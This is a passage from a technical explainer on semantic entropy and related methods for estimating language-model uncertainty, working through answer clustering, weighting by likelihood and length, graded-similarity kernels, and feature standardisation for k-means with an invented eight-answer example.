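5. Give each answer a weight *wᵢ*, add up the weights in each cluster, and divide by the total to get the cluster's share.
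6. Compute the entropy of the shares.

In symbols, for a cluster *C*:

$$P(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad SE = -\sum_C P(C) \ln P(C)$$

Of the eight invented answers, A starts the Canberra cluster, and B, C and D match A and join it. E does not match A, so it starts the Sydney cluster. F and G do not match A but do match E, so they join the Sydney cluster. H matches neither A nor E, so it starts the Melbourne cluster. This takes 10 comparisons, compared with 28 for checking every pair.

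Checking only one member per cluster assumes that equivalence is transitive. An NLI model may classify A as equivalent to B and B as equivalent to C, but not A as equivalent to C. The clusters then depend on the order of the answers. *HEDGE* (2025), which deals with questions about images, instead tests all pairs and merges any answers connected by a chain of mutual entailments. The order then makes no difference, but a single false link can join two large clusters.

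The settings vary between papers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in each direction, and it clusters a short answer extracted from the full text instead of the text itself. *Semantic Uncertainty* found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough and that a temperature of 0.5 gave the best results. The temperature result conflicts with some later evidence for higher temperatures.

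The number of clusters alone helps predict whether the model is right. In the same paper, a 30-billion-parameter model gave ten answers to each trivia question. These fell into 1.89 clusters on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The cluster count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

A long passage makes many claims, so two passages rarely mean exactly the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions, with the original claim included among the answers. Regenerating each sentence instead wouldn't have worked, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession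 without contradicting each other.

### Three ways to weight the answers

Likelihood and length affect the calculation only through the weights in step 5. The table shows three choices of weights for answers A to H, with entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The maximum entropy for three clusters is ln 3, or about 1.10.

| Weight of each answer | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy |
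|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (counting) | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| exp(−average NLL) | 0.750 | 0.187 | 0.062 | 0.70 |
| exp(−total NLL), the full probability | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.004 |

The clusters are the same in every row. Counting makes the model look very unsure, while full probabilities make it look almost certain.

The third row depends heavily on the shortest answer. Probability falls with length, so A, which has only 4 tokens, holds 79% of the total weight. If the model had also produced a two-token answer, "Sydney", that made the same claim as E with the same average NLL of 1.3, its probability would be 0.074. That is about 180 times the probability of E, only because the answer is shorter, and it would raise the entropy from 0.004 to 0.28.

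Weighting each answer by exp(−average NLL), the geometric mean of its token probabilities, avoids this. According to *Semantic Uncertainty*, dividing by length amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length, which is only sometimes roughly true. In that paper's experiments, length normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage whose reference answers vary in length. It made no difference on trivia questions, whose reference answers are nearly all short. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses the average NLL to stop long answers from contributing too much to the entropy.

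The invented set exaggerates the differences because it contains answers that random sampling would hardly ever produce. In a real sample, probable answers turn up more often, so the counts reflect the model's probabilities without any weights. Also weighting answers by their full probabilities counts those probabilities twice, unless one first removes duplicate strings.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the count-based version performed about as well as the likelihood-weighted one. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results, with the two versions differing by at most 0.013 in AUROC for Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B on five datasets. Counting is therefore a reasonable choice when a provider doesn't disclose token probabilities.

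The estimator in the 2023 paper differed from step 6. It added up the full probabilities in each cluster without dividing by the total, and then averaged −ln *p*(*C*) over the clusters:

$$SE \approx -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{C} \ln p(C)$$

For A to H this gives (0.17 + 7.80 + 31.2) / 3, or about 13 nats, far above the maximum of 1.10. Most of that comes from the Melbourne cluster, which has almost no probability. The paper calls the estimator unbiased, but that would require averaging over random draws, so that each cluster counts in proportion to how often the model produces it. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does average over draws, with unnormalised cluster probabilities and no adjustment for length.

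### Leaving the cluster probabilities unnormalised

Dividing by the total discards information about how much probability the sampled answers cover. If all eight invented answers were a thousand times less probable, their shares would stay the same and the entropy would still be 0.004. But the sum of their probabilities would fall from 0.848 to 0.00085, leaving nearly all the probability outside the sample. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability outside the listed meanings "unexpressed mass". With the original probabilities, it is at most 0.152, since some of the missing strings would also mean "Canberra".

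Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, argue on these grounds against normalising. When a model scatters its probability over many fragments, normalisation can still give one fragment a large share, which looks like confidence. Their score adds up the raw probabilities of all clusters above a threshold:

$$\text{Conf} = \sum_{C:\, P_{\text{raw}}(C) > \tau} P_{\text{raw}}(C), \qquad P_{\text{raw}}(C) = \sum_{i \in C} p(y_i \mid x)$$

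The method is designed for questions with several right answers. Asked for a headache drug, a model might say "ibuprofen" twelve times out of twenty, "acetaminophen" six times and something wrong twice. Eighteen answers are right, but the agreement (the share of answers in the largest group) is only 0.6 and the entropy is high.

The test used 12,000 questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. The table compares three versions of the score for Llama 3.1 70B, each with its own tuned threshold.

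| Cluster weight | AUROC, one correct answer | AUROC, all questions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.806 | 0.767 |
| Normalised probability | 0.779 | 0.705 |
| Share of samples | 0.771 | 0.730 |

With the threshold at zero, the other two versions always add up to 1, so they can't rank anything. The raw sum does as well as before, scoring 0.805 and 0.767, and no longer needs clusters.

The raw sum isn't a probability, though, because it counts a repeated string every time it appears. For *N* draws at temperature 1, its expected value is

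$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x)\Bigr] = N \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)^2$$

The sum on the right is the chance that two independent draws produce the same string. With no threshold, the score is close to a measure of exact agreement, and two equally probable right answers still halve it. That may be why its AUROC also falls on the mixed questions. On 500 ordinary questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, plain agreement did better, with 0.780 against 0.756. The raw sum also keeps all of total NLL's length bias. It seems best suited to short answers to questions that may have more than one right answer.

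### Where entailment models go wrong

Semantic entropy depends on correct clustering. If ten answers all mean "Canberra" and the NLI model wrongly puts one in a separate cluster, the count-based entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. In the invented set, splitting D from the other "Canberra" answers raises the entropy from 0.97 to 1.26, while wrongly merging "Melbourne" with "Sydney" lowers it to 0.69.

Most audits find such errors in a modest share of cases. *Semantic Uncertainty* compared the classifier with hand labels for 300 generations and found it 92.7% accurate on trivia and 95.5% accurate on CoQA. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* used Claude 4.5 to check the clusters from a larger DeBERTa model, with people reviewing its verdicts, and found them 94% accurate. Most of the errors were false splits between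 wordy refusals that all meant "I don't know". *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a smaller model and found false merges, with 8% of 200 merged pairs clearly wrong, so it kept exact string matching as its main test.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example where the NLI model follows its rule but the result is still poor. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two clusters and flagged a confabulation, even though most readers would think the answers agree.

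Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue more broadly, in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, that entailment is the wrong relation, because the aim is to know whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. They took 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as France's capital. NLI models gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.27 when they paired a full sentence with the bare name from the answer key. Length thus affects semantic entropy even when the weights don't depend on it, since clustering alone can make a model look uncertain when its replies vary between short and long.

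NLI models also take longer when there are many answers. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, so the model runs 380 times if it checks every pair in both directions. Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question, which is usually much less than the time needed to generate the answers. The shortcut in step 2 reduces this time when there are few clusters. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limits each pair to 100 tokens in some of its experimental runs, which saves time but could cut off the words that distinguish two long answers.

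### Clustering embeddings

A sentence encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. For twenty answers, the encoder runs only twenty times, and comparing the embeddings then takes simple arithmetic.

Raveendran and colleagues attach the question to each answer, embed the result and group the embeddings with K-medoids. This algorithm picks *K* actual answers as cluster centres, called medoids, assigns every other answer to the nearest one, and searches for the centres that make the distances small. The number of clusters isn't known in advance, so the method tries every *K* from 2 to 10 (or the number of answers, if smaller) and excludes results in which every answer stands alone. It then chooses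 among them as follows:

1. Reject any *K* that produces a loose cluster, meaning one whose average distance to its medoid exceeds a threshold τ.
2. For the rest, compute the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when clusters are compact and far apart.
3. Stop increasing *K* once the index improves much less than it did at the previous step. A second threshold, γ, defines "much less".
4. If there is no such point, take the *K* with the lowest index.

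With *Sᵢ* for the spread of cluster *i* and *Mᵢⱼ* for the distance between clusters *i* and *j*, the index is

$$DB = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_{j \ne i} \frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

The final score is ordinary semantic entropy with full-probability weights. It had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though often by small margins. For Falcon 7B on trivia, it scored 0.796, against 0.791 for the NLI version, with standard deviations of about 0.02. The comparison also favours this method somewhat, because both thresholds were tuned for each combination using correctness labels, which ordinary semantic entropy doesn't need.

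The method looks for two or more clusters and uses a single cluster only when all the embeddings are practically identical, so a model that gives the same answer in several wordings will normally get a score above zero. If the sample contained only A to D and the method separated A from the other three, the entropy would be 0.51 instead of 0.

Embeddings can also miss a contradiction. Hoche and colleagues rewrote correct answers to change only the key fact, then compared each pair using a general-purpose encoder. The mean cosine similarity was 0.91. Such encoders mostly measure topic and wording, which are nearly the same in "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid." The language model's own internal states were little better at separating contradictions, with a similarity of 0.87 for contradictory sentences that end the same way.

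*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with each answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the distance between them exceeds a limit. To avoid false certainty about borderline answers, the method then treats each answer as belonging partly to every cluster, in proportion to (1 + cosine similarity) / 2. In the paper's example about the capital of Australia, nine sampled answers are "Sydney" and one is "Canberra", and the partial memberships give the clusters weights of 0.87 and 0.13.

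Real embeddings would probably give a very different result. If the two cluster centres had a similarity of 0.9, a "Sydney" answer would belong about 51% to the Sydney cluster and 49% to the other, so the final weights would be nearly equal however the answers split. The example's weights would require centres that point in almost opposite directions. A formula in which membership falls more steeply with distance would avoid this problem.

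### Asking a judge model

Researchers can also use a general-purpose language model to check whether two answers agree. Liang and colleagues treat this as a separate family of methods and note that it is more flexible than using an NLI model. For example, the prompt can include a rule that a date and its year count as the same answer.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) sample 16 answers at temperature 0.5 and have a judge sort them into groups. An answer's confidence score is the share of samples in its group. Their main experiments use one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to both generate and evaluate answers. On 1,500 short factual questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 when the model stated its confidence as a number.

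A judge usually takes more compute than an NLI model or an encoder because each comparison is a call to a full language model. Its flexibility also creates a new kind of error. If the prompt allows a year to count as equivalent to a date in that year, then "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "1 May 1998", which contradict each other. An algorithm that compares each answer with only one member per cluster could then put all three in the same cluster.

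Matta and colleagues leave out refusals and truncated answers before computing the shares. This avoids the problem of NLI models scattering refusals across clusters. But if a model refuses fourteen times out of sixteen and gives the same answer the other two times, that answer gets a confidence of 1. Keeping all refusals in one cluster would preserve the warning that the model usually refused.

### Graded similarity

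In all of these clusterings except Karimi and colleagues' soft one, two answers count as either the same or different. Semantic entropy therefore separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues use this example in *Kernel Language Entropy* to motivate a graded measure. The date and the year in the BSkyB case are likewise related but not equivalent.

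One method treats the answers as points in a network. The weight *Wᵢⱼ* of the link between answers *i* and *j* is computed from the NLI model's probabilities in both directions. The graph Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*, where *D* is the diagonal matrix of each answer's total link weight. The eigenvalues of *L* reflect how connected the network is. If the answers form groups that are linked internally but not to each other, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups.

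The next step turns the Laplacian into a matrix of similarities, called a kernel. The paper offers two:

$$K_{\text{heat}} = e^{-tL}, \qquad K_{\text{Matérn}} = \Bigl(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2} I + L\Bigr)^{-\nu}$$

The heat kernel describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links in a time *t*. The Matérn kernel has two settings, κ and ν, and becomes more like the heat kernel as ν grows. After scaling the kernel so that its diagonal adds up to 1, one computes the von Neumann entropy, which is ordinary entropy applied to the kernel's eigenvalues λ:

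$$KLE = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

When a link of weight *w* joins two answers, the eigenvalues of the scaled heat kernel are 1/(1 + *q*) and *q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* = *e*^(−2*tw*). These eigenvalues give the following entropies.

| Link weight | *t* = 1 | *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 (partly similar) | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 1 (same meaning) | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Two unrelated answers have the same entropy as two separate clusters, and partial similarity lowers it. But the result depends strongly on *t*. At *t* = 1, two answers with the same meaning still have more than half the maximum entropy. If *t* is very large, even weakly linked answers have entropy close to zero. Nikitin and colleagues suggest choosing the settings on validation data, or plotting how quickly the entropy falls as links are added to an artificial network and avoiding values where it collapses.

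The paper proves that, for any set of clusters, there is a kernel whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy. With the eight invented answers and equal weights, the matrix has 0.125 in every cell where both answers name the same city and 0 elsewhere. Each city's block has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the answers (0.5, 0.375 and 0.125), so the von Neumann entropy is again 0.97.

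The method needs no token probabilities. It takes about as much compute as comparing all pairs with an NLI model, since the matrix arithmetic is negligible for ten or twenty answers. Because similarity spreads through the network, the method is likely to misjudge some answers. A vague reply such as "Sydney or Canberra" may be linked to answers naming either city, which makes those two groups look more alike than they are.

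Independent tests have given conflicting results on how much graded similarity helps. In the experiments of Hoche and colleagues, the heat-kernel version had an average AUROC of 0.677, against 0.610 for semantic entropy with NLI clusters. But when Raveendran and colleagues tested Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, the heat kernel scored below semantic entropy on eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset. Graded similarity may help most when the NLI model often splits equivalent answers, because scoring two such answers as only partly similar distorts the uncertainty estimate less than putting them in separate clusters.

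### Training an encoder to recognise the same fact

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement for the NLI model. They sampled many answers to NQ-Open questions from Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Two correct answers to the same question should express the same fact, while a correct and an incorrect answer should not. Each training example therefore consists of a correct answer *a*, a second correct answer *b* and an incorrect answer *c*. With *s* for the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the loss is

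$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a, c) - s(a, b) + 0.2\bigr)$$

This reaches zero once the similarity between the two correct answers exceeds the similarity between *a* and *c* by at least 0.2. The encoder reads the question together with each answer. In use, two answers join the same cluster if their similarity exceeds 0.5.

The test covered six models, three of which also read images, with three datasets each. The new encoder improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. It raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 and that of the heat-kernel method from 0.677 to 0.756. The time spent comparing answers fell to 0.03–0.04 seconds per question. Retraining the encoder without the question lowered the best average from 0.759 to 0.742, so most of the gain came from the training pairs. The encoder also shows which tokens matter for the fact, and weighting token entropies by that importance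 raised the average AUROC of a single-answer score from 0.640 to 0.678.

These gains support the view that the comparison step is a serious weakness, but other users would probably see smaller gains. Semantic entropy scored only 0.577 on trivia in this test, whereas *Semantic Uncertainty* reported 0.83 and Raveendran and colleagues about 0.79 on the same dataset with other models and settings. The gains were also largest on trivia and web questions, which resemble the training data. On adversarial questions about images, semantic entropy's score rose only from 0.637 to 0.666.

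Although the encoder is trained on correctness labels, it only learns to compare answers, not to judge whether they are true. The paper reports that it also groups identical wrong answers together, so better clusters don't help with an error that the language model repeats every time.

### Turning clusters into a multiple-choice question

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, use the clusters for something other than entropy. They show the model its own distinct answers and ask it to choose between them:

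1. Generate one greedy answer and several random ones, eight in the main experiments.
2. Cluster them with an NLI model, starting with the greedy answer.
3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option for each cluster, plus "None of the above".
4. Give the question to the same model and read off the probability of the label for the greedy answer's option. That probability is the confidence score.

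For the invented answers, the options would be Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and "None of the above". The score is the probability of a single label token, so the length of the original answer no longer affects it directly.

The grouping rule is looser than bidirectional entailment. Two answers can share a cluster if the NLI model finds no contradiction in either direction, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would normally stay together. But a vague answer contradicts very little, so it may join whichever cluster comes first.

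Clustering keeps the model from splitting its probability among options that mean the same thing. If each of the eight answers had its own option, a model that was sure of Canberra would have to divide its probability among four of them. Across seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the full method had an AUROC of 0.924 to 0.940 on trivia, compared with 0.874 to 0.914 without clustering and 0.737 to 0.890 without sampling. Without sampling, the method only asks the model whether one proposed answer is true. On Natural Questions, a harder set of search queries, the full method scored 0.821 to 0.853, compared with 0.741 to 0.787 without clustering.

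The scores were also closer than the alternatives' scores to the observed rate of correct answers. The paper measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. On trivia, the Brier score was between 0.072 and 0.118, compared with 0.117 to 0.215 for asking about a single answer.

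Two additional samples were enough for competitive results, while some other methods needed sixteen, so the reduced sampling can make up for the extra question. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities. The greedy answer also comes first in the list of clusters, so if it always appears as option A, the method would overestimate the confidence of a model that tends to choose A. Shuffling the options and averaging the results would be an easy check.

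## Putting likelihood and length on a common scale

Grouping answers by their numeric features needs no entailment model or judge, only a way to measure how far apart two answers are. The usual choice is Euclidean distance. For two answers with lengths *ℓ* and average NLLs *v*:

$$d_{ij}^2 = (\ell_i - \ell_j)^2 + (v_i - v_j)^2$$

Euclidean distance on the unscaled values adds squared tokens to squared nats per token, so a difference of one token counts as much as a difference of one nat per token. In the invented set, A and E differ by 2 tokens and 1.2 nats per token, so the distance between them is 2.3. A and B differ by 6 tokens and 0.1 nats per token, so their distance is 6.0. The "Canberra" answer A is therefore much closer to the "Sydney" answer E than to B, the other "Canberra" answer.

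Over all eight answers, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 368 for length and 2.46 for average NLL, so length accounts for 99.3% of the total. An algorithm such as k-means minimizes the squared distances between answers and their group's mean, so likelihood has almost no effect on how it groups them. With two groups, it returns the short answers {A, B, E, F} and the long answers {C, D, G, H}, and half the answers in each group are correct.

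If we record length in thousands of tokens, its squared deviations add up to only 0.000368, and k-means splits the answers by average NLL instead of length. This separates "Canberra" from the other cities, but only because of an arbitrary choice of unit.

The same thing happens with real data. *A nonparametric model for quality control of database search results*, a paper on identifying proteins, clusters records on two scores. One is typically about 2.5 but can exceed 10, and the other lies between 0 and 1. The second score had no effect on the groups k-means found in the raw values. In *The impact of neglecting feature scaling in k-means clustering*, Wongoutong (2024) tested k-means on ten data sets with known groups. One describes penguins by three lengths in millimetres and body mass in grams. K-means put 56% of the penguins in the right species using raw values and 96% after standardising.

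### Standardising the eight answers

Standardising replaces each value with its distance from the feature's mean, measured in standard deviations (SDs):

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Length has a mean of 14 and an SD of 6.78, and average NLL has a mean of 0.75 and an SD of 0.555. After standardizing both features with these values, the distance from A to E is 2.18 and the distance from A to B is 0.90, so A is now closer to B, the other "Canberra" answer.

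The table shows the sum of squared distances to the group means for the two ways of splitting the set. Under k-means, the split with the smaller sum is better.

| | {A, B, E, F} and {C, D, G, H} | {A, B, C, D} and {E, F, G, H} |
|---|---|---|
| Raw length | 80.00 | 360.00 |
| Raw average NLL | 2.44 | 0.04 |
| **Raw total** | **82.44** | **360.04** |
| Standardised length | 1.74 | 7.83 |
| Standardised average NLL | 7.93 | 0.13 |
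| **Standardised total** | **9.67** | **7.96** |

After standardising, the best split puts the four "Canberra" answers in one group and the four wrong answers in the other. This split is easy because the invented numbers give all the wrong answers a high average NLL. If the model had been confident about Sydney, standardising would not have helped separate it from Canberra.

The margin is also small enough that k-means can miss the better grouping. The algorithm improves a starting guess step by step. If it starts from the short and long groups, it stays there even after standardising, because every answer is already nearest to the mean of its own group. Running it from many random starts and keeping the grouping with the lowest total avoids this.

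Running k-means from only one random start may explain a popular warning against standardising. *Feature standardization considered harmful* (R-bloggers, 2021) simulates 100 points in two groups. The group centres are 6 apart on one feature and identical on the other, and each group has an SD of 1 on both. k-means finds the groups in the raw data but fails completely after standardising. Standardising shrinks the useful feature by a factor of about 3.2, because its SD includes the gap between the groups. But the true split should still have the lower total squared distance to the cluster centres, at about 1.1 per point, against 1.36 for a split along the useless feature. The code used R's default of one random start, so more starts would probably have recovered the groups.

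### Choosing the reference set

The simplest way to get the mean and SD is to compute them from the answers to the question at hand, as in the example above, but this erases the absolute level. Suppose the model answers a second, harder question with the same eight lengths and with every average NLL 2 nats higher, so that perplexity runs from about 8 to 30 instead of from 1.1 to 4.1. The mean also rises by 2, so all the z-scores stay the same, even though the model is much less sure of its answers to the second question.

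*Why and When You Should Avoid Using z-scores in Graphs* (Moeller, 2025) describes the same problem in psychology. A z-score of 0 for anxiety probably means a normal level in a representative sample but a clinically high one among patients with anxiety disorders. Z-scores also don't preserve ratios. H's average NLL is 13 times A's, but their z-scores are +0.99 and −1.17, whose ratio is meaningless.

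*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows exactly how much information such centring removes. The paper describes each of 1,018 models by its log-likelihoods *ℓ* on *N* = 10,000 texts. It subtracts each model's mean, and then each text's mean, to get centred values *q*. The squared distance between two models splits into two parts:

$$\|\ell_i - \ell_j\|^2 = \|q_i - q_j\|^2 + N(\bar{\ell}_i - \bar{\ell}_j)^2$$

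The last term is the difference in overall level, which centring removes. The paper uses the centred values to compare the shapes of the models' distributions, but draws its main maps from the uncentred ones, which keep the level. With sampled answers, one usually needs the level to decide whether to trust the model on a question at all. Standardising within a question makes more sense for comparing candidates for the same question using several features. With a single feature, it doesn't change their order.

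Pooling answers from many questions preserves differences in level between questions, but some of those differences may have nothing to do with confidence. Suppose half of the pool consists of short answers to trivia questions, with a mean of 5 tokens and an SD of 2, and half consists of paragraphs with a mean of 105 and an SD of 20. The pooled mean is 55 and the pooled SD is about 52. A trivia answer of 15 tokens is five SDs above the mean for its task, but its pooled z-score is −0.77, close to the −0.96 of a typical 5-token answer.

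Pooling traces from several models causes a similar problem. *U-Space* (2026) combined reasoning traces from three models on four benchmarks. The median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, so length carried some information about correctness. But the lengths on TriviaQA also had a second peak, because the models tended to produce traces of different lengths. A clustering algorithm could easily use that peak to group the traces by model.

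A sensible compromise is to collect reference answers from many questions for one model, task and prompt, compute the means and SDs once, and reuse them for every new question. If the figures for A to H were the reference statistics (in practice, eight answers are far too few), the harder question's average NLLs would have z-scores from 2.4 to 4.8, making the rise in uncertainty obvious. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) test their confidence score this way. They compute the means and SDs on four fifths of the questions and apply them unchanged to the rest, holding out each fifth in turn.

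Software can undo this scaling without the user noticing. Moeller points out that SPSS, a widely used statistics program, automatically standardises continuous variables before its two-step cluster analysis, though not before k-means. If someone runs the two-step analysis on one question's answers, already scaled with reference statistics, SPSS will standardise them again within the question and remove the level.

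Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also use a reference set that belongs to one question but doesn't consist of the answers to it. They represent a reasoning trace and the four answer options as embeddings, and measure how much closer the trace is to the nearest option than to the second nearest. Some of that gap comes from the question's wording, which pulls almost any trace towards certain options. They therefore estimate the mean μ and SD σ of the gap from a pool of traces drawn across questions, and standardise the observed gap *g* with them:

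$$\tilde{g} = \frac{g - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

This removes the effect of the question without removing the signal that all of its own traces share.

Reference statistics can go out of date. For example, a new prompt that asks for full sentences would make nearly every answer look unusually long. Standardising also doesn't correct for a change in how a signal relates to correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off. A higher log-probability for the answer predicted correctness with reasoning off but error with it on. A z-score of +1 for average NLL would then suggest an error with reasoning off and a correct answer with it on.

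### Skewed lengths and outliers

The mean and SD describe a feature best when its values are roughly symmetrical, and lengths usually aren't. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts. For the average prompt, the SD of the length was larger than the mean, and the 99th percentile was nearly 11 times the median. The longest tenth of the responses contained 36% of the total length. Lengths are skewed partly because the chance of stopping varies greatly with what the model is writing. For example, it is very unlikely to stop in the middle of a structured data object.

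Taking the logarithm of length before standardising helps because it turns ratios into differences, so the step from 10 to 20 tokens counts as much as the step from 500 to 1,000. But even log-lengths often include extreme values. In the same data, a log-normal distribution, which assumes that log-lengths follow a bell curve, fitted only 60% of the prompts adequately, while a version with heavier tails fitted 93%. For short factual answers like A to H, the logarithm makes little difference, and the best split stays the same.

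A single outlier can distort the scale for all the other answers. Suppose a ninth answer is 500 tokens long. The mean length rises from 14 to 68 and the SD from 6.78 to 153, so A and H, which were almost three SDs apart, are now only 0.13 SDs apart.

The median and the interquartile range (IQR, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) are much more stable. Adding the ninth answer moves the median from 14 to 16 and the IQR from 10 to 12. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the median length of several generations as the training target for a model that predicts output length.

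Robust scaling keeps the ordinary answers spread out but leaves the outlier far from them. The 500-token answer is about 40 IQRs above the median, and k-means with two groups would put it in its own group. One solution is to clip extreme values to a fixed limit. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* clips the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods because a few extremely improbable texts would otherwise have a large effect on the distances. For sampled answers, it's worth reading a few outliers before clipping, because a very long answer may be a loop or a refusal followed by a lecture, and a separate label would describe it better than a clipped number.

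Standardising also fails when a feature doesn't vary. If the model answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter, every length is 1, the SD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The feature carries no information, so one can drop it or set all its z-scores to 0. An SD close to zero is more dangerous because the calculation still works. Suppose a model gives the same string eight times, and small numerical differences between runs change its average NLL in the fourth decimal place. Standardising within the question turns that noise into z-scores of ordinary size, and k-means will then split one repeated answer into two groups. Setting a minimum SD prevents this, as does standardising with reference statistics from many questions. The IQR fails more easily than the SD, since it is zero whenever seven of eight draws are identical.

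### What studies of scaling have found

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about how to scale data before clustering. Milligan and Cooper (1988) compared eight ways of standardising in a simulation study that Raymaekers and Zamar (2019), in *Pooled variable scaling for cluster analysis*, call the main benchmark. The artificial data sets varied in the spacing between clusters, and some had outliers, noisy distances or useless features. Dividing by the range (the maximum minus the minimum) recovered the true clusters best across four clustering methods, while the z-score did worse in several situations. Steinley (2004) reached the same conclusion for k-means.

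Other studies disagree. Raymaekers and Zamar cite a 2001 paper by Vesanto that recommends the SD for k-means. Schaffer and Green, in *An Empirical Comparison of Variable Standardization Methods in Cluster Analysis* (1996), compared six standardising methods against no standardising on ten large data sets. Raymaekers and Zamar read the result as a case against both the SD and the range, while Moeller cites it in support of the range. In Moeller's table of four more recent studies, the best method differs in nearly every row, with ranks, logarithms and z-scores among them, and she calls the evidence inconclusive.

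Wongoutong's results are the clearest on whether to scale features at all. The table shows the mean share of items that k-means grouped correctly, for five data sets whose features had different units and five whose features all had the same unit.

| Scaling | Different units | Same unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.662 | 0.767 |
| z-score | 0.914 | 0.764 |
| Percentile | 0.908 | 0.775 |
| Median and IQR | 0.905 | 0.794 |
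| Maximum absolute value | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Range | 0.886 | 0.793 |

Length and average NLL have different units, so the left-hand column is the relevant one. When the units differed, any scaling was far better than none, and the choice of method mattered much less. Scaling by the range ranked last among the five methods in that column, contrary to the older simulations, but five data sets are too few to settle the ranking.

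Raymaekers and Zamar explain why the SD can do badly. If a feature separates the groups well, the gap between them makes its SD large, and dividing by that SD shrinks the very feature that was most useful. They propose a pooled SD, which measures only the spread within groups. For each feature separately, the method:

1. runs k-means on that feature alone, with different numbers of groups;
2. chooses the number of groups by comparing the fit with the fit on evenly spread random data;
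3. divides the feature by the typical distance between a value and the mean of its group.

If the feature shows no grouping, there is only one group and the result is the ordinary SD.

In the invented set, average NLL falls into two tight groups, so its pooled SD is 0.071 instead of 0.555. Length shows no clear groups, so its SD stays at 6.78. The next table compares the two splits under each scaling. Totals are comparable only within a row, and a ratio above 1 means separating "Canberra" from the rest scores better under k-means.

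| Scaling | Short and long | "Canberra" and the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.44 | 360.04 | 0.23 |
| SD | 9.67 | 7.96 | 1.22 |
| Range | 1.64 | 0.92 | 1.78 |
| Pooled SD | 489.7 | 15.8 | 30.9 |

Dividing by the range works better here than dividing by the SD because it gives more weight to a feature whose values sit in two clumps near its extremes than to one whose values are evenly spread. This happens because the clumped feature has a larger SD relative to its range. It is probably part of why the range did so well in simulations with clear clusters.

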